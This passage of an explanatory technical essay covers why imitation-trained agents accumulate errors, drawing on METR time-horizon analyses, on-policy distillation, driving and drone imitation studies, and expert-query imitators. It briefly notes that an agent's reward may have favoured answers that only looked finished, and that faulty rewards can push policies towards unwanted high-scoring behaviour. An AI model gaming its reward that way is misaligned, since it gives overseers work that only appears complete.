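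Tasks of similar length can have very different failure rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same failure rate, nearly all of them would have had mixed results. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty shifts the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

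Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for people. The curve fitted about as well as METR's. These results persuaded Ord that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was puzzled that κ for Opus 4.5 was similar to that of other models, because a lower value would have explained the wide gap between its horizons.

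But the mixed-task example would also appear to have a falling failure rate, because the successes come increasingly from the easier kind of task as tasks get longer. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve with κ below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate rises during the task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the chance of succeeding in both of two runs at a given length equals the chance of succeeding in one run at twice that length, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. If the failure rate rises during a task, the single-run chance falls to that level before the length doubles.

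Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with a significantly falling failure rate. The results pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models in the original data and for nine of the ten strongest in the enlarged task set, but for none of them when Zhao used only the enlarged set's tasks with measured human times. The difficulty of tasks for agents may also grow faster than the time they take people, which would produce the same pattern without any change during a run. The analysis is a preprint by a single author who relied heavily on AI assistants, and it rests on several assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at different points.

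Newer measurements have not resolved the question. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 tasks that take people at least 8 hours, up from 14. When METR added its latest result in May 2026, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### A teacher that scores the student's own text

*On-policy distillation* reduces exposure bias by training a student model on text that it has written itself. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure for a question Q:

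1. The student writes an answer y of N tokens.
2. At each position i, a teacher model reads the question and the student's text so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, by reducing the average over i of D(teacher, student), where D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

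As in DAgger, the labels cover states that the learner reaches. But the expert here is a program, so it can label every token, and its labels give the probability it assigns to each alternative.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a teacher and student of the same size. The teacher, already trained on such problems, solved 20.5% of the test set, and the student solved 14.4% before distillation. After distillation, students did better than their teacher, and those trained on their own text did better than those trained on fixed answers. Both models were weak by current standards, so the result is better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the size of the gain.

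The teacher may also be the same model as the student, given extra information. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher sees the problem and a reference solution, while the student sees only the problem. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this helps when a stronger teacher is unavailable or too expensive. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies the idea earlier in training, where the student continues passages from ordinary training text for up to 512 tokens and a fixed teacher scores the result.

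The teacher's scores are useful only if they remain good after the student makes a mistake. A teacher that conditions on errors, as the models without reasoning did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, could assign a high probability to another error. Giving the teacher a reference solution should reduce this risk, because the solution shows where the answer ought to lead. The student may also be too small to represent the teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether some way of querying the expert could avoid the factor of H in that case.

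### Models that no longer only imitate

The analogy with behaviour cloning is closest for models trained only on human text and demonstrations. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on complete answers and whole tasks, so the model's own earlier tokens are part of its training. Sinha and colleagues note that Ranzato and colleagues proposed such training in 2015 as a remedy for exposure bias, so that a model would learn to correct its mistakes instead of adding to them.

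Exposure bias is therefore only one possible cause when a current agent fails on a long task. The reward may have favoured answers that looked finished but weren't, the practice tasks may have been too short, or the agent may lack knowledge that only the later stages require. METR's curves include failures from all of these causes, so neither a low 80% horizon nor a falling success rate on longer tasks is evidence against imitation in particular.

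A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model, one on demonstrations and one with rewards, until they were equally accurate on single steps, and then compare them on long tasks with injected errors. Sinha and colleagues came close to this when they compared models with and without reasoning, but the reasoning models differed both in their training and in how much they wrote before each answer.

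## Errors that cannot be undone

A language model that adds a number wrongly may still correct the total later, but a drone that hits a tree cannot undo the crash. The bounds for discrete actions allow for such states by letting the recoverability parameter μ grow as large as the horizon. They also assume that the loss at each step is at most 1. This is reasonable when a mistake makes a kart lose part of a lap. But if a car can kill someone, the harm may outweigh any number of good steps, so a small average loss gives little assurance that the policy is safe.

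A skilled expert avoids states from which recovery is impossible, so the recordings show neither the danger nor the actions that could still have prevented it a moment earlier. No demonstration can teach a robot to recover once it is in such a state, so it has to learn to escape from the states just before it.

Changed dynamics move the point after which an error cannot be undone. The car from the first section approaches at 14 metres per second and starts to brake 20 metres before a stop line. If a stationary lorry is at the line and the road is dry, the car needs 14 metres to stop, so the policy can brake 0.4 seconds late, or about eight decisions, without a collision. On ice the car needs 98 metres, so a policy that copies the expert's rule perfectly starts braking 78 metres too late to avoid the crash.

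### One wrong decision in a thousand

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 1,000 decisions per run, and at one of them it must turn or fall down an open stairwell. The expert always turns. Each of the three policies below agrees with the expert on 99.9% of recorded decisions.

| Where the policy makes its errors | Runs that end in a fall |
|---|---|
| At one harmless decision per run | None |
| At random, equally often at every decision | 1 in 1,000 |
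| Always at the turn | All |

The quadratic bound does not distinguish the three policies, because H²ε is 1,000 for each, which is the cost of losing an entire run. Training may even favour the worst policy, because only one recorded pair in 1,000 comes from the turn, so a network that always drives straight on has a very low loss.

Scoring the turn separately would expose the problem, but engineers can do this only if they already know which decisions are critical. Otherwise they have to run the robot, and they need about 3,000 runs without a fall to show with 95% confidence that it falls less than once in 1,000 runs.

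### Scores on recorded data and actual driving

Researchers in autonomous driving distinguish *open-loop evaluation*, which compares a policy's outputs with recorded driving, from *closed-loop evaluation*, in which the policy drives the car. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well open-loop results predict closed-loop results. They trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car, tested each at several stages of training, and correlated its steering error on recordings with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town and weather.

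| Score on recorded data | Strength of correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Squared error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, recordings with noise added to the expert's actions | 0.54 |
| Squared error, forward camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Errors in choosing between left, straight and right, forward camera | 0.65 |

The side cameras and the noise help because they show the road roughly as it looks from a car that has strayed. Adding up errors over successive steps, which should reveal a steady drift, did not improve the correlation. The figures cover only the half of the networks with the better recorded scores. Leaving out the worst networks usually weakens a correlation, but engineers choosing a policy to deploy would be comparing good ones.

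Two of the networks had similar errors on the recordings. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed every time, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The crashing network's large errors were brief and barely affected its average error.

Codevilla and colleagues found the same masking in real dashcam footage. One network predicted the driver's action correctly 78% of the time overall, but only 32% in turns. They did not test that network by having it drive. Nearly all their other evidence comes from one simulator in which the expert program controlled the throttle and brake.

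Newer benchmarks still show a gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that the two rank planners differently on nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs. On another collection, nuScenes, a model can score well by extrapolating the car's current motion, much like the copycat policies described earlier. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that complex models have come close to human scores on an open-loop benchmark, but that these scores only weakly reflect closed-loop ability. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure recovery or accumulating errors.

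### Sixty days of driving without a collision

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tested pure imitation at Waymo, a self-driving car company, using about 30 million examples from human drivers, or 60 days of continuous driving. The network received a top-down drawing of the scene and predicted the car's path, so it did not have to interpret camera images or operate the pedals.

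The cloned policy stopped at signs and red lights and followed lanes, but it sometimes got stuck behind a parked car or hit it. The recordings contained no collisions, so the only evidence that collisions are bad was that drivers did not have them. The researchers made three additions:

- **Disturbed paths.** They moved the car in a recorded example by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some of these paths hit other cars or left the road.
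- **Penalties.** Training penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users or the area off the road. The disturbed paths gave these penalties something to act on.
- **Imitation dropout.** For a random half of the examples, training ignored the imitation loss and used only the penalties and related losses.

In 20 simulated tests, the car approached a bend off-centre and pointing the wrong way. The plain clone never recovered. The policy recovered in half of the tests with only the disturbed paths added, and in all of them with all three additions. When passing a parked car, the full version collided in 10% of tests, while the others collided in about half. The full version was sometimes too aggressive, though, and in two tests it grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass a slow car.

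The plain clone nevertheless had the lower error on 10,000 held-out examples of expert driving. The full version later drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### Adding a reward on the hardest scenarios

Another Waymo study let the policy practise. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenarios. They trained a policy to maximise

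E[ Σ γ^t R(x(t), u(t)) ] + λ E[ log π(u | x) ].

The first average is over the policy's own simulated runs and the second is over the recordings, so λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward R has only two penalties, one for coming within a metre of another vehicle and one for coming within a metre of the road's edge or crossing it.

A separate model ranked the scenarios by how likely a collision or near miss was. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth. A policy fails if it collides or leaves the road, and its progress is the distance it covers compared with the distance the human driver covered. Closed-loop imitation here means training in the simulator without a reward for safety.

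| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Progress, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenarios, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than cloning. Across all scenarios, it had no advantage over closed-loop imitation. It also covered less ground, which may have made some collisions easier to avoid.

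The other cars in the simulation replayed their recorded movements and could not react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method. In 15 of them, the policy's car left the recorded path and one of the other cars ran into it. A real driver in that other car might have braked. The researchers used the same simple model of the car's motion for training and testing, so they did not test the effect of a change in dynamics.

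### What driving developers now use imitation for

Waymo no longer publicly describes human demonstrations as its main source of improvement. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company used to rely heavily on manual driving data, but its cars have now driven far more miles autonomously than manually. Waymo trains the driving policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. It also uses a model called the Critic to find poor driving in the cars' own records, then generates better alternatives as training data. Like DAgger, this second method collects corrections for states that the policy itself reached.

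Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replaying recorded traffic insufficient because the other cars do not react to the policy. It also describes a separate onboard system that checks every planned path and can block a dangerous one. These are the company's own descriptions, and they include no measurements of how much each part contributes to safety.

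Training still often starts with imitation. Vanhoucke's slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, describe a Waymo model that first copies expert demonstrations and then trains on preferences between behaviours, because the original objective may be incomplete or wrong. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, with an imitation term to keep the policy close to human driving. It reports a collision rate three times lower than that of imitation-based methods.

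Some developers use human recordings to build the practice environment. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) trains a policy in a simulator derived from real driving data, without hand-written driving rules. *Lao Siji* adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that could keep its lane but not turn at junctions. Closed-loop training improved the model, but removing the examples of sideways self-correction eliminated most of the gain.

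The move to closed-loop training is incomplete, partly because simulating realistic camera images takes a lot of computation, as the survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* points out. According to *LaWanle*, most further training of driving models that work directly from sensor data still uses recorded states. Even *ZTRS* (2025), which claims to be the first such system to use no imitation, learns from recorded scenes and uses open-loop scores as its reward.

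### Pushing the expert towards danger

Ordinary noise injection disturbs the expert in random directions, few of which lead to a dangerous state. In *MPC-SafeGIL*, a method from Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, the disturbance deliberately steers the expert towards obstacles. At each step of a simulated demonstration, the method works as follows:

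1. It simulates hundreds of possible control sequences from the current state and scores each by how close it comes to an obstacle.
2. It combines the safest sequences and takes their first action as the direction of escape.
3. It pushes the robot the opposite way, with a random strength up to a set limit.
4. It records the action that the expert chose, without the push.

If the safest way past a tree is to the left, the method pushes the drone to the right, and the recording shows the expert steering left from close range.

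Qiu and colleagues trained policies for a small quadrotor with eight distance sensors. In simulation, the new policy flew safely in 73% of 100 runs, compared with 41% for ordinary cloning. On the real drone, the new policy completed 9 of 12 flights without a collision, and the cloned policy completed 3. If the two policies were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

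The clone also failed in a way that would not appear in a collision count. When it met an obstacle, it correctly backed away, but it kept going backwards after a clear opening appeared. The expert had rarely flown backwards in the ordinary recordings, so they contained few examples of switching back to forward flight. The training data for the stopped car that never sets off has a similar gap. The new policy backed away, turned and flew through the opening.

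In one real flight, the clone hit an obstacle. When the researchers restarted the clone in simulation from just before the collision, it avoided the obstacle. They suspect that the real drone's dynamics, sensors and surroundings differed from the simulated ones, but the replay does not show which difference mattered. The clone's lower score on the real drone is weaker evidence of a difference, because a policy with a true success rate of 41% would complete three or fewer of 12 flights about one time in five.

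With a simulated four-legged robot, raising the limit on the push from 30% to 70% of the control range cut collisions from 37% to 19%, but an even stronger push can put the robot where no action will save it. The method also uses the simulator's dynamics to work out which direction is dangerous. In a strong wind, the drone may have to turn away earlier than the expert ever did.

A test with a simulated racing car suggests that a last-moment safety filter cannot replace this training. The researchers gave the clone a filter that took over whenever it predicted a collision within the next 50 steps. The clone still collided more often than the MPC-SafeGIL policy did without a filter, because the filter could not always prevent a collision when the car was already heading for the kerb at high speed.

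### Asking the expert for help

Most theory on imitation assumes that the task restarts after a failure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop this assumption, so their imitator gets a single run with no resets. An imitator that can recognise when it is uncertain could hand the decision back to the expert.

The imitator starts with a list of policies that the expert might be following, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities whenever it sees the expert act. At each step it considers only the leading candidates. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and asks the expert with the remaining probability. Suppose the only actions are left and right, and there are two leading candidates, one that goes left 90% of the time and one that goes left 60% of the time. The imitator then goes left with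 probability 60%, goes right with probability 10%, and asks the expert with probability 30%.

Let θ be the probability that the imitator asks the expert to choose the action. If the expert's true policy is among the leading candidates, the imitator by itself never chooses an action more often than the expert would. Each action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the expert. An action that the expert would never take has probability zero, so the imitator can avoid a fatal action without having seen its consequences.

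The guarantee requires three things:

- The list contains the expert's exact policy. Let w be its prior probability.
- The threshold α for counting as a leading candidate is well below w. The true policy then stays among the leading candidates for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- The world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and the expert's own policy does not depend on who acted before.

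With A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over the whole run is at most

S = A(24/w + 12)/α³.

The imitator can keep asking forever, but it must do so less and less often. Now take an event that the expert would cause with probability p within t steps. While the true policy stays among the leading candidates, the imitator's probability of causing it is at most roughly

t²S / [ln(t²S/27p)]³,

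leaving out a small correction. This limit falls as p falls, but only with the cube of a logarithm.

Both limits are weak even in a favourable case. With two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.01, S is 120 million, so the limit on queries would allow the imitator to make one at every step for 69 days at 20 decisions a second. Over 1,000 steps, the limit on the probability of a bad event is below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10^−21,000. For realistic risks, the guarantee is therefore useful only when p = 0.

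A small experiment went far better than these limits suggest. An imitator recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who left for good if the recommendations clearly did not suit them. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients needed a recommendation in only three eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those. Its roughly half a million candidate policies included the true one, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic for a real expert.

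Practical systems use simpler signals. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier methods that hand control to an expert when a predicted error crosses a threshold, or when several trained copies of the policy disagree. One method keeps the expert in charge until the predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold. The expert then makes more decisions but is interrupted less often. Help also has to arrive in time. If a person needs two seconds to take over, a car at 14 metres per second travels 28 metres before they do, twice its stopping distance on a dry road.

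### Whether uncertainty reveals changed dynamics

These methods measure uncertainty about what the expert would do, and that uncertainty may not rise when the dynamics change. As with SeqRejectron, if all the candidate policies share the craft's old control rule, they still agree when a higher gain makes that rule unstable, so the imitator never queries the expert.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator could do better in principle, because its candidates may depend on the whole history. Some might steer more gently after the craft overreacts, while others carry on as before. If both kinds fit the recordings, they disagree after the first large swing, and the imitator asks the expert. An expert who is present can then adapt to the new gain. But if the expert would also crash, the guarantee doesn't protect against a crash, because it only compares the imitator with the expert.

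A more direct check is to predict the next state and compare it with what happens, as Daftry and colleagues did to estimate the wind around their drone. But this check works only after an action that reveals the change. A car cruising at a steady speed may not detect the ice until it brakes. If it first brakes 20 metres before the lorry, it detects the ice almost at once but still cannot stop in time. A light test of the brakes 100 metres earlier would have given it time to stop.

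### Faulty rewards

These dangers do not make reward maximisation safer in general. A cloned policy has no reward to exploit, so its training does not push it towards unwanted behaviour that scores well. Its errors come from gaps in the data and the limits of the network. When a policy is trained on a faulty reward, better optimisation can make unwanted behaviour more common.

Lu and colleagues used a reward that penalises closeness to other vehicles and to the road's edge but has no term for progress or comfort. A car standing still in its lane with a metre of space around it therefore gets the highest possible reward. The policy trained on the reward alone covered only 71% of the human driver's distance, swerved more and accelerated abruptly. In one example, it slowed down in a junction and another car hit it from behind.

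The imitation term supplied much of what the reward left out, such as normal speeds and most traffic rules. Adding a small reward for progress also helped without making the car much less safe, but a large one made performance worse. Imitation can therefore make a simple reward usable, but someone still has to choose how much weight each term gets.

This protection is strongest in states that the recordings cover. In other states, Lu and colleagues explain, the policy relies mainly on the reward. A fault in the reward therefore has the most influence in the rare and dangerous states that the researchers added the reward to handle.
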